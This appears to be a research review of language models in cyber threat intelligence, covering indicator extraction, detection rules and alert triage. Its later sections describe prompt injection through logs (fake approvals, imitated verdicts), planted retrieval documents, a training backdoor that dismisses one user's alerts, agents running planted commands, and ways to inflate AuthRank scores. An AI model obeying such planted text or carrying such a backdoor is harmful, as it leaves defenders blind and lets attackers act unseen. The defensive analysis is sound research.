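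The correct files would have contained 38 links in total. GLM 5.2 produced 73 links, including all 38 correct ones, so nearly half of its links were false. GPT-5.5 also found all 38, but produced 67 links in total. Opus 4.8 produced fewer false links but missed four correct ones, with 34 of its 48 links correct.

The reference software cannot catch such errors because it checks only the form of the file and has no record of the intrusion to compare the links with.

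A wrong label for a program passes the same check. Suppose the Papermoth attackers also installed Deskhand, an invented remote-support program that many IT departments use. With the usual identifiers and dates added, either of these records would be valid:

```
{ "type": "tool",
  "name": "Deskhand" }

{ "type": "malware",
  "name": "Deskhand",
  "is_family": false }
```

Vasan and colleagues point out that a recipient can block malware immediately, but a tool may be running legitimately on the recipient's own network. If the model labels Deskhand as malware and a recipient automatically blocks everything with that label, its IT staff lose the program they use to repair other people's computers, and they may well need that program to undo the block.

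All three models chose the right label for 19 of 21 programs. Two errors in 21 is about 10%, but with so few programs the true error rate could plausibly be between 1% and 30%. Even a correctly labeled program can be wrongly blocked. A system that blocks every hash linked to malware would still block Deskhand if a model labeled it a tool but also linked its file hash to Papermoth. The experiment produced such links, in which a model attached one program's hash to other programs as well.

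### Extraction from published reports

Most of these inputs were raw evidence, but a collection program usually gathers finished prose. Prose should be easier in one respect, because its author has already picked out what matters.

*Uncovering Reliable Indicators* (Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, 2025) tested IoC Searcher, a simple pattern-matching tool, on ten threat reports in which two analysts had confirmed 517 indicators. The tool missed only 9 of them and returned 126 false ones, a precision of about 0.80. The rule that reported everything in the sandbox records had a precision of 0.09. The two methods differ in detail, but much of the gap is probably because the people who wrote the threat reports had already selected which indicators to include.

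Some of the remaining errors would cause serious trouble on a blocklist. IoC Searcher returned 52 harmless values that appeared in the report, such as github.com, msn.com and the public DNS resolver 1.1.1.1. It also mistook file names such as do.zip for domains.

Froudakis and colleagues also checked the entries for the same ten reports on AlienVault, a widely used exchange for indicators. The entries omitted 67 of the confirmed indicators and included 64 others. Most of the 64 did not appear in the reports, and many were alternative hashes of a listed file. These may be correct and useful, but nobody can verify them by reading the report.

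The researchers' own system uses a pattern-matcher to collect every candidate and then a language model to label each one from its context. Combining them in the same way might help with sandbox reports, where the fixed rules missed nothing but the models were better at rejecting harmless values.

Language models also add things that a report does not support. In *Kitten or Panda?* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4 a report on the hacking group Lyceum after removing its table of the group's techniques. GPT-4 named nine techniques that were not in the table, of which two were valid and seven were false. This test used a single report and an old model, but newer models made the same error with sandbox evidence.

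High precision on a test set can also be misleading. *Proactively Detecting Threats* (2026) reports a precision of 0.958 for Gemini models, but several of the models it tested labeled between 18 and 51 of the 52 harmless indicators as malicious. The test set contained about 250 malicious indicators, so labeling everything as malicious would have given a precision of about 0.83. Doing the same on ordinary network traffic, where harmless values are far more common, would give a precision close to zero.

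### Writing detection rules

Ghaffarzadegan, Nour and colleagues (2026), in *From Threat Intelligence to Detection*, present AutoSigma, a system that turns threat reports into Sigma rules. It works as follows:

1. A model extracts the software flaws, hacking groups and techniques that the report mentions.
2. The system looks these up in public databases and adds details that the report omits.
3. A model splits the attack into single steps.
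4. For each step, the system finds the most similar rules in SigmaHQ's collection, to use as templates.
5. A model adapts the template, and a second model scores the draft and criticises it. They repeat this up to five times.

The researchers tested AutoSigma on 20 blog posts about cloud security for which people had already written rules. Using GPT-4o-mini, it produced an average of 21 rules per post, all of them valid, and fully covered 83% of the human-written rules. LLMCloudHunter, an earlier system, produced 8 rules per post and covered 74%. In a separate test on five reports about the hacking group APT41, 87% of AutoSigma's rules were valid without the second model's criticism and 100% were valid with it.

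The researchers counted a rule as valid if a converter could translate it into a search query. They also write that a valid rule should detect at least one relevant malicious event, but they leave tests on live alerts to future work and report no count of false alarms. The Papermoth rule that flags every user of Ledgerwren would pass the converter check. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026) lists other ways a valid rule can fail, such as searching the wrong log or relying on data that the organisation does not collect.

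AutoSigma's extra output is also hard to interpret without logs. For each blog post, it wrote an average of 12 rules with no human-written counterpart, which the researchers count as additional coverage. With the same model, its rules for the five APT41 reports covered 37 techniques the reports had not mentioned. Some of these may be sensible inferences, but an analyst labelling evidence as strictly as Vasan and colleagues did would count any technique without evidence as an error. Most of GPT-4's additions to the Lyceum report were wrong.

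AutoSigma's developers assumed that reports are authentic, but they tested how it handles accidental damage. They altered characters in the reports at random, and at a 10% contamination rate the output's similarity to the original stayed above 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. This score compares overall meaning, so it would hardly change if one digit of an IP address were wrong, even though the resulting rule could block an uninvolved party.

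The CTI-REALM benchmark comes closer to working conditions. Microsoft carried out attacks on its own Linux machines and cloud systems, based on 37 public reports and other references, and collected logs that also contained harmless activity. Agents can test queries on these logs, and they submit both a Sigma rule and a query for Microsoft's log system. The quality of the final detection counts for 0.65 of a maximum score of 1, and the steps along the way count for the rest.

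In March 2026 the best of 16 model configurations, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.637 overall. It earned 0.372 of the 0.65 points available for detection, or 57%. Newer models would probably do better. The score is not directly comparable with AutoSigma's 100%, but it suggests that writing a rule that finds the right events is much harder than writing one that converts. Only the query is tested against the logs, though, and another language model grades the Sigma rule.

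### Reports that disagree or go out of date

A model that reads many sources also has to handle disagreements between them. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) collected failures from a wide range of threat intelligence tasks and sorted them by cause. One answer could fail for several reasons.

| Cause of failure | General-purpose models | Specialised security agents |
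| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources that contradict each other or are out of date | 36% | 26% |
| Threats unlike those the model knows | 34% | 31% |
| Misleading associations | 20% | 12% |

These percentages are rough. Many of the tasks have no single right answer, so the researchers identified failures partly by how little an answer resembled a reference text. Four language models then did most of the sorting, and people checked the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers.

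Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many unrelated flaws together. In one case, a threat report mentioned one of these flaws, and GPT-5 wrongly concluded that attackers had exploited all of them in the same campaign. The same mistake with the Papermoth post would put weather.example on the blocklist only because it appears in the same paragraph as the attackers' servers.

In another case, after attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers in 2021, some advisories stated that the patches fully solved the problem, while others warned that the attackers' backdoors could survive patching. A system built on a Qwen model produced a falsely reassuring answer from these conflicting reports. An automatic response that closed the incident after patching would have left any surviving backdoors in place.

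As one remedy, Meng and colleagues changed details that should not matter, such as the report's date or the victim's industry, and ran the model again. If the conclusion changes, it probably rested on the wrong evidence. Combining the answers from several altered versions improved scores on every task, usually by less than 0.1. They also tried grouping sources that disagreed, attaching dates to claims, and allowing the model to give no answer. With their full set of such measures, failures from conflicting reports fell from 25% to 4% for general-purpose models.

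Checking for consistency does not help when the source itself is wrong, though, as with the payroll company's address.

### Judging alerts with and without the logs

Models can also misjudge an alert because they lack the relevant logs. In the paper behind Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026), models without a structured workflow were less accurate, but they also had much less data, which makes the result less surprising than the article suggests. The article describes the same model going from useless to accurate once it had the workflow, with "the same alert and the same data".

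In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) used web server logs from two half-hour periods, one during an attack and one without. They invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour". Working alone, each model received the alert and a summary of how many events had occurred and which addresses appeared most often.

In the workflow, a model first chose from a set of prepared database queries, and could add one of its own and a keyword search. Ordinary software ran these and limited the number of results. The model then summarised the evidence in a separate step, and finally gave a verdict or asked for one more round. Each model judged the attack 100 times under each condition:

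| Model | Alone: malicious / uncertain / harmless | With workflow: malicious / uncertain / harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 99 / 1 | 94 / 6 / 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 0 / 100 | 81 / 15 / 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 65 / 35 | 95 / 2 / 3 |

Without the workflow, the models never identified the attack. They answered "uncertain" in 264 of 400 verdicts, which is reasonable given such thin evidence, and wrongly cleared the attack in the other 136. With the workflow, they wrongly cleared it only seven times. Even without the workflow, a system that sends uncertain cases to an analyst would have been fairly safe with GPT-5-mini, but Gemma would have cleared the attack every time.

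In the half-hour with no attack, the models using the workflow wrongly reported one in only 2 of 400 runs. GPT-5-mini, which had detected the attack every time it was present, answered "uncertain" in all 100 of its runs. It never wrongly reported an attack, but an analyst would still have had to examine every alert.

The experiment covers only one attack and one quiet period, so the 100 runs measure how consistently a model judges the same case, not how well it would judge 100 different cases. The models were also small and cheap, and some were already old.

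A workflow can reach the correct verdict and still list an indicator that nobody should block. In one of the paper's examples, the workflow found 286 failed logins for a user called daryl and rightly concluded that someone was guessing passwords. Its summary also listed the source of the attempts, 127.0.0.1, as an indicator of compromise. Every computer uses that address to refer to itself. If a pipeline copied it into a threat feed, recipients that blocked it on their own machines could stop programs on the same computer from communicating with each other.

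## Experiments in which researchers plant false or hostile text

An attacker who plants text can try to choose which mistake a model makes. Researchers have tested this by planting text in public reports, document collections that models search, training data and logs. Success rates range from 0% to 100%, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers set up their tests.

### Fake reports and human readers

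In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues found that even GPT-2, a weak early language model, could write threat intelligence that experts accepted. They trained it further on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 reports on hacking groups. Then they gave it the first sentence of a genuine text and let it write the rest. One of the resulting texts mixed correct details with the false claim that APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, was Russian.

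Ten professionals with an average of 15 years' experience each judged 56 texts, half of them genuine, without using a search engine:

| Text | Judged true | Judged fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine (280 judgments) | 206 | 74 |
| Machine-written (280 judgments) | 220 | 60 |

The experts accepted 79% of the fakes and 74% of the genuine texts, so they probably accepted anything that seemed plausible. The paper gives their overall accuracy as 36.8%, but these counts make it 266 out of 560, or 47.5%, which is about chance. At work, they could have looked up APT41.

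The researchers also fed fake text into a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts that security programs query, and it then returned wrong answers. An attacker would need only a blog or an account on a site that such a program collects from. The researchers did not test whether the wrong answers would lead to a block or a detection rule.

People have not become better at recognising generated reports since. In *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?*, Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec (2025) used a model small enough to train on one desktop computer, and cybersecurity professionals correctly told its reports from genuine ones about 50% of the time. *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) report that participants could not recognise generated reports, whatever their background.

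Pietrzak and colleagues had more success with a detection program, which was right 98.5% of the time on its test set and 88.5% of the time on unfamiliar data. If fakes are rare, most of its alarms would be false even at 88.5% accuracy. With 10 fakes among 1,000 reports, it would catch about 9 fakes and wrongly flag about 114 genuine reports, assuming it erred equally often on both kinds.

Detecting machine-written text is also a poor way to tell whether a report is true, because honest organisations such as Cisco use models to draft reports, and people can write false ones themselves.

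### Fake posts and automatic filters

Programs that collect threat intelligence from social media often start with a classifier that decides whether a post is about security. In *False Alarms, Real Damage*, Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025) attacked this classifier. The attacker in their test can post publicly but cannot see inside the classifier.

The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite real security tweets, keeping the style but removing the security content. In one example, a warning about remote code execution, a flaw that lets an attacker run programs on someone else's computer, became an announcement of a "Remote Configuration Expansion" module. They revised their prompt over five rounds and checked the results against the classifier, so a real attacker would need either a way to test posts on the target classifier or a good copy of it.

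The classifier, a small neural network built for this task, accepted 97% of the fakes. GPT-4o, which had helped to write them, accepted 75%, and GPT-5-mini accepted 68%. The researchers had generated 11,074 fakes, and three analysts kept 9,734 of them as realistic. The 97% is a share of those 9,734. If the fakes that the analysts rejected count as failures, the rate is 85%.

These false alarms waste time but would rarely cause a block, because a post about a configuration module contains nothing for a firewall to block. Another part of the experiment came closer to planting false facts. The researchers took real warnings and replaced the names of companies, products and flaws with others of the same type, so that a warning described the wrong product. The classifier accepted 82% of 23,547 such texts. These results are hard to count as errors, since the texts were about security, so a later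 step has to check whether they are true.

Fakes can do more damage if the classifier learns from them. Some teams retrain a classifier on posts that their analysts have confirmed, so the researchers added 9,402 fakes, labelled as security-related, to the training data. The classifier's F1 score was 0.93 after the first 500 fakes and 0.90 after 4,500. After all 9,402, it was 0.57, and the classifier missed half of the genuine warnings.

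This result depends on analysts confirming thousands of fakes. The three analysts in the study knew the texts were fake and judged only whether they resembled security writing, so nobody tested whether an analyst at work would have confirmed them. The experiment also ended at the classifier, so no fake became a blocklist entry or a rule.

### Documents planted in a store that a model searches

A model's training data soon go out of date, so many systems let the model search a collection of reports before it answers. The search picks the passages that best match the question, and the model bases its answer on them. An attacker therefore needs to write a document that matches the question and get it into the collection, which is easy if a program fills the collection from public blogs.

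Jia and colleagues tested this on a collection of about 300 excerpts from security companies, news reports and Wikipedia. For each of five questions about well-known hacking groups, they planted ten false passages, such as claims that the Russian group Cozy Bear was Chinese. The search about Cozy Bear then returned only one genuine article, and a search about Scattered Spider returned only planted text.

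In the researchers' scenario, attackers had set up a new domain for a future malware campaign. Before using it, they published a single blog post in which a made-up security executive said the domain belonged to a harmless browser extension and advised readers to suppress alerts about it. The post also cited the domain's clean record on VirusTotal, which proves very little because almost any domain has a clean record until somebody uses it in an attack. The post was enough to mislead the model. When the researchers asked about the domain, the model answered that it was benign and cited the post.

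New threats are the easiest targets because few honest documents compete with the planted ones. Let *h* be the number of honest passages about a subject and *p* the number of planted ones. If they all match the question equally well, the planted share of what the model reads is on average:

```
p / (h + p)

well-known group   h = 40, p = 1    1/41 = about 2%
new domain         h = 0,  p = 1    1/1  = 100%
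```

For the well-known group, the attacker would need 40 planted passages to make up half of what the system reads. In practice fewer would be enough, because an attacker can write passages that match the likely question more closely than genuine ones do. This is probably how ten planted passages displaced the articles on Cozy Bear.

The same arithmetic applies to false accusations. People rarely publish articles saying that an address is harmless, so a post that falsely accuses a payroll company's address, 198.51.100.20, of serving malware may be the only document about that address.

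The domain test covered one case, used an invented domain, and ended with an answer to an analyst. Jia and colleagues built it to demonstrate a defence based on the credibility of sources, so they did not need to measure how often the attack works. But if a SOAR program closed alerts based on such answers, the Papermoth attackers could get files-depot.example cleared before infecting anyone.

### Poisoned training data

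An attacker can also corrupt the model itself. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) imagine a security team that downloads a free model for sorting alerts. An attacker has trained it to dismiss every alert about one user, Alice. This attacker needs full control over the training and must also persuade the team to install the model.

The researchers trained two small models on about 1,000 invented alerts, of which 85% were harmless. For the poisoned versions they added 100 malicious alerts about Alice, labelled as harmless. They tested each version on ordinary alerts and on further malicious alerts about Alice:

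| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Llama: Alice's alerts dismissed | Qwen3 4B: accuracy | Qwen3: Alice's alerts dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Correct labels | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Poisoned | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Two of Karlsen and Eilertsen's conclusions are doubtful. They conclude that the poisoned models had a reliable hidden weakness, but Qwen3 dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts even after training on correct labels. They also conclude that the poisoned models would still look like an improvement on the untrained ones, but a program that called every alert harmless would be right about 85% of the time on the original data, more often than either poisoned model.

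The results may also have a simpler explanation than a hidden trigger, which is that the poisoned models called every alert harmless. Both scored exactly 82.7%, and the untrained Qwen3 scored 17.3%. These two figures add up to 100%, as they would if the untrained model had called every alert malicious, the poisoned models had called every alert harmless, and the researchers had tested them all on the same alerts. The paper does not report how the poisoned models classified malicious alerts about other users, which would show which explanation is right. A model that dismissed every alert would also be dangerous, but a team would probably notice within days that it was receiving none.

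Other research makes a targeted attack plausible, though. Karlsen and Eilertsen cite Souly and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the number of planted documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as the model and its training data grow. A defender therefore can't rely on a large training set to dilute a few planted documents. Karlsen and Eilertsen also cite Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models with hidden behaviours that survived later safety training.

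The alerts in this experiment all had the same three fields. The researchers did not connect the models to SOAR software, so a wrongly dismissed alert only produced a wrong label in a test file.

### Hostile text in logs

Prompt injection through logs needs very little access, because the request that carries the attack can also carry the text meant to hide it.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. They wrote artificial log entries, 120 of them malicious in each test, and added hostile text to a field that an outsider controls. The model had to label each entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. They counted an attack as successful if the model called the entry benign, left the attack out of the summary or played it down, or advised doing nothing.

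Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked when the model had to label an entry, and worked at most 15% of the time in the other tasks. Orders disguised as encoded data never worked. The same log entries often got through with different hostile text, so the failures serve as a rough control, showing that the model could recognise the attacks in these entries when nothing misled it.

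Two other methods were much more effective. One was a false claim of authority, for example that the security team had already approved the entry. The other imitated the end of the log and added a finished verdict. Averaged over all four methods, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one. An attacker would not use the average method, however. These are the success rates of the best method in each case:

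| Defence | Labelling | Summarising | Recommending a response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Prompt marks log fields as untrusted data | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking, plus a filter that removes suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking, plus a fixed set of permitted outputs | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Each rate in the table has a margin of error of 7 to 9 points, so small differences mean little. But permitting only a few outputs clearly did not help with labelling. This restriction keeps unexpected text out of the next program, but it doesn't prevent a wrong label of "benign", because "benign" is a permitted output.

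Summaries were the weakest point because they can mislead without containing a false statement. In the 96% case, none of the summaries contained an explicit verdict of "benign". They left out the attack, played it down, or included a conclusion that no action was necessary, so a program that searched the output for the word "benign" would have found nothing wrong.

The test ended with advice, which nobody carried out. The rates may also be a poor guide to newer models. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier research on prompt injection, and it predicted that plain orders would get 92% of malicious entries labelled benign, but the real figure was zero.

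### Agents that can run commands

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) came closer to testing real actions. Shah gave eight models tools to read cloud logs and run commands, and asked them to investigate and fix faults. The logs contained 32 planted commands written as repair instructions, and Shah ran each test five times. The software intercepted the commands before they could take effect. These agents were for repairing faults, not for use in a SOC, but they read the same kind of log, and an outsider could plant the text by sending input that causes an error.

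| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command, hostile logs | Ran any dangerous command, harmless logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
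| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The other columns should be compared with the last one. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on hostile ones, so most of its risk came from being allowed to make repairs at all. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but the hostile logs still influenced it. It ran dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of tests with hostile logs and in none with harmless logs, although it recognised the injection 72% of the time. Shah used simple text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous, so the two columns on dangerous commands are approximate.

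Shah added one sentence to the prompt telling the models to report their findings and not to make repairs, which greatly reduced how often they ran planted commands. Llama still ran them in 30% of tests, but no other model did so in more than 2%. The instruction would be unnecessary for a model that had no tool for running commands.

Microsoft's commercial filter detected only one of the 32 planted commands and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. The surrounding timestamps and error messages apparently made the commands look normal. Wording also affected whether the models obeyed. GPT-4o resisted one crude command in all five attempts, but obeyed another in all five when the text cited an invented company procedure.

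Agents that manage computer systems have also been vulnerable to an attack through telemetry, the measurements and logs that a system produces about itself. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that the attack succeeded 90% of the time on average against agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and evaded three injection detectors. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the agents compromised the systems they were managing, and that cleaning the telemetry first blocked the attack without hurting normal performance.

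### Cover stories from an attacker who tries again

All these attackers used fixed text. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested an attacker who learns from failure against a current model, Gemini 4, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 flash-lite. Canale simulated a company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. The system closed an alert if a model called it benign with enough confidence, so the test did reach an automatic action, though only in simulation.

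Fixed instructions hardly worked. Flash-lite closed one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. Canale then had another model play the attacker. It wrote text for fields that a real intruder controls, such as a program's command line or the stated reason for an access request. It saw only the verdict before trying again.

| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
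| Closed without any planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Share of the rest closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
| Share of the rest closed after all attempts | 56% (up to eight) | 17% (up to four) |
| The same, with fixed limits on what the model may close | 30% | 8% |

For Gemini 4, 17% of the remaining 24 attacks is about four, the same number it had closed by mistake without the attacker's help. Retrying did not raise the success rate against Gemini 4 within four attempts, but it more than doubled the rate against flash-lite.

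The texts that worked were cover stories built on false factual claims. One claimed that the engineers in charge had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair, and another gave a ticket number. Canale had already told the models to treat every field as untrusted data, but a model can follow that instruction perfectly and still accept the story. To check the claim, it would have to look up the ticket.

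Canale also tested the attacker against a complete system, in which fixed rules send the riskiest alerts to analysts without using the model. The attacker failed to hide any of seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but both times the same attack had raised another alert that the attacker could not influence. With only seven cases, the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 35%.

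### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of these experiments tried to get something harmful past a model, although false blocks caused most of the damage in the older poisoning cases. No one in these studies planted a harmless company's address in a report and tracked it as a model extracted it and it passed into a feed and then a firewall. Galloway and colleagues came closest with a harmless file that got their own domains blocked, but the file was a program rather than text. The payroll company therefore can't use the published success rates to estimate how likely it is to be cut off.

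Artificial traffic makes the attacks look easier to study than they are. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, 60% of the log entries were malicious, and Canale's simulated company suffered about 49 attacks a day. Canale also ran the detection system on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which included a staged intrusion. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the system found the intruders only once. A model reviewing its alerts would almost never receive the one that an attacker wants closed. In the simulation, the complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of attacks of other types, and an intruder who triggers no alert has no reason to plant a false explanation for it.

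Working systems also have safeguards that most of the tests lacked, such as lists of addresses that nobody may block, expiry dates, and analysts who can look things up. The laboratory rates are therefore probably higher than the rates in working systems, but nobody knows by how much. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) notes that much of the evidence about agents in IT operations comes from tests of general-purpose agents, which give no estimate of safety in production.

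Fixed attack texts have the opposite effect, because real attackers can change theirs. Shah cites a study in which attackers who adapted got past all eight of the defences tested. Canale's attacker did adapt, but it was a small model with a limited budget. It also learned the verdict after every attempt, which an intruder usually can't do. An intruder could partly make up for this by renting the same public model and testing the story on it beforehand, which would leave no trace in the victim's logs.

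## Tracking where each claim came from: designs and test results

Some false entries will get past any filter, so a security team also needs to be able to withdraw them. If the payroll company from the Papermoth example complains that its customers can't reach it, the team has to find out why 198.51.100.20 is on the blocklist, what else came from the same claim, and which other networks received it.

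### What the record must hold

A provenance record that answers these questions might look like this:

```
entry        block 198.51.100.20
source       blog.example/papermoth, fetched 1 Dec 2026, 02:14
saved copy   the page as fetched, SHA-256 b41f...
passage      sentence 6: "The malware also contacts 198.51.100.20."
steps        02:14  page to plain text     cleaner 3.2
             02:15  text to indicators     model M, version 2026-10-14
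             02:15  scanner lookup         0 of 95 malicious
             02:16  indicators to STIX     converter 1.8
approved by  nobody
sent to      02:20  own firewall
             03:00  Company B, over TAXII
             03:00  public text list
```

The team needs the saved copy because the blogger can edit or delete the page. The quoted passage helps locate the error. If sentence 6 is in the saved copy, the blogger was wrong, and if it isn't, the model made it up. An ordinary program should check this by searching the copy for the quoted words, because the model's own account of its evidence is not reliable enough. Vasan and colleagues found that models struggle to ground every claim in the evidence they receive.

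Recording the model's version helps when a fault is found later. If one version turns out to confuse victims' addresses with attackers', the team can list everything that version produced. Rerunning the model would not be a good substitute for that record, because it may give a different answer the second time.

The record has to include every step because false information can enter after the source. When Russian providers blocked Telegram in 2017, the list of banned domains was accurate, but the lookup of those domains returned wrong addresses. If the record had named only the list, investigators would have looked for the error in the wrong place.

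### What STIX carries

STIX can record some information about where a claim came from, but most of its fields for this are optional. The current version, 2.1, became a standard in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021), and OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) corrects it.

| Field | What it records | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| created_by_ref | Who created the STIX record | Who made the claim. For Papermoth, the field would name the team that ran the model |
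| created, modified | When the creator made and last changed the record | When the post appeared, and when a program read it |
| confidence | A number from 0 to 100 | The reason for the number |
| valid_from, valid_until | The period in which to use the indicator | Whether anyone has checked the claim since |
| revoked | Whether the creator has withdrawn the record | The reason, and what happens to copies |
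| external_references | Sources outside STIX, such as a blog post | Which sentence supports the indicator |

None of these fields is meant for the model's version, the processing steps or the list of recipients. A team can add its own fields, but other organisations' programs may ignore them. The list of recipients probably belongs in the sender's private records, since few companies would want to publish their partners' names.

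Revocation is also limited because only the creator of a record may issue a new version of it, including the version that revokes it. This stops strangers from cancelling each other's indicators. But if Company B republishes the payroll company's address under its own identifier, revoking the original leaves Company B's record in force. STIX has a "derived-from" link for such cases, and a careful recipient could follow it back and notice the revocation, but Company B doesn't have to add the link and its customers don't have to follow it.

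### Withdrawing a retracted report

Suppose the blogger retracts the Papermoth post. By then, the team has five entries connected with it. Some rest on the post alone, one has separate support, and two come from other entries. The team's records could express this as follows:

```
files-depot.example   = post OR own sandbox run
203.0.113.45          = post
198.51.100.20         = post OR partner's feed
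partner's feed        = post
payroll.example       = 198.51.100.20 AND address lookup
check-in rule         = post AND 203.0.113.45
```

OR means either source is enough, and AND means the entry needs both. The payroll company's domain, payroll.example, is on the list because a program looked up which names use the blocked address, so a search for entries that mention the post would not find the domain.

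To withdraw the post, a program sets "post" to false and works through the list. It keeps the domain files-depot.example because the team ran the malware itself and saw it download a file from there. It removes the other four entries, including the payroll company's address. That address also appears in the partner's feed, but the partner had copied it from the same post. Without the fourth line, the partner's copy would look like independent support and the false entry would stay.

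The program then contacts every destination in the record. It deletes the entries from its own firewall and sends Company B a revoked version of each record. Subscribers to the public text list receive no revocation. The address disappears from the next edition, and they unblock it only if their software replaces the old list instead of adding to it.

This withdrawal also unblocks 203.0.113.45, which the attackers do use. If the blogger had corrected only sentence 6, a record of exact passages would have let the program remove just the payroll company's address and domain.

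A retraction can also be false. Someone who steals the blogger's password could retract the post, and a program that acted on every retraction would then unblock Papermoth's servers. The team should therefore treat a retraction as another claim with its own source.

### Scoring sources with AuthRank

A provenance record helps after a mistake, but Jia and colleagues use information about a document's origin earlier, to decide whether a model should rely on it. Their system, AuthRank, gives each document a credibility score based on PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links from other pages.

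Threat reports rarely cite each other explicitly, so AuthRank infers the citations. It takes each pair of documents on similar subjects and has a language model, Gemma 2, rate from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues the older one's discussion. The rating becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older. The basic score of a document d is then:

```
a(d) = (1 − β) / n  +  β × Σ [ w(j,d) / W(j) ] × a(j)

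n        number of documents
β        0.85
w(j,d)   weight of the link from document j to d
W(j)     total weight of all links from j
```

The sum covers every document j that links to d. Each document therefore starts with a small equal share and passes 85% of its score to the documents it builds on. Three adjustments follow:

```
time decay      a'(d) = a(d) × max(0, 1 − 0.01 × months past r)
author          g(d)  = average a' of the authors' earlier documents
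final score     R(d)  = a'(d) + g(d), rescaled so that the
                        lowest in the collection is 0 and the highest 1
```

A document keeps its full score for r months, a period the operator chooses. Thirty months after that period ends, its score is 70% of the full value. If a document has several authors, the system averages their credibility.

For each question, the system retrieves the most similar passages, twice as many as it needs. It then ranks them by AuthRank and gives the model the top half, along with their scores and an instruction to consider the scores. Selecting by similarity first prevents a famous but irrelevant document from displacing a relevant one.

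The researchers tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a standard set of questions and documents, with one to five poisoned documents added per question. They report that accuracy improved by "about 10-15%" in most cases but don't specify whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. Starting from 40%, accuracy would rise to 50 to 55% in the first case and to about 45% in the second. MS MARCO has no dates or authors, so this test could not measure the benefit of the time and author adjustments.

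The model correctly answered four of the five questions about hacking groups from the previous experiments. For those four, the best genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, and the best planted source between 0.25 and 0.33. For the fifth, the system retrieved only planted passages, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer. That was the right response, but it shows that sorting can't help when every retrieved passage is planted.

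Four correct answers out of five are weaker evidence for AuthRank than they seem, because the paper gives no results for these questions without it, and a model may well know from its training that Cozy Bear is Russian. Wikipedia, which anyone can edit, was also the top source for two of the correct answers, so an attacker might do better to change a trusted article than to publish a new one.

In the other experiment, a single planted post had led the model to call the attackers' new domain harmless. With AuthRank, the model answered that it did not know. The planted post scored 0.05 and was replaced by a genuine but less relevant document that scored 0.21.

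An unknown researcher's honest warning about the domain would probably have scored just as badly. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often AuthRank suppresses genuine new reports. The first report of a new attack has no later documents building on it, and time decay doesn't help because it only lowers the scores of old documents. AuthRank is therefore weakest when a threat is new, which is when a security team most needs the information.

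The researchers also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the score. Under the formula, an attacker who knew about it could easily raise it. If two later articles build only on a vendor's report and nothing builds on those articles, the report scores 2.7 times as high as a document with no links (1 + 2 × 0.85). If an attacker published a false report and ten follow-ups that build only on it, the false report would score 9.5 times as high as a document with no links (1 + 10 × 0.85). The author adjustment might offset some of this, unless the attacker also used a respected author's name.

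Honest copying has a similar effect, because a later article that repeats a claim without checking it adds as much to the score as one that checks it.

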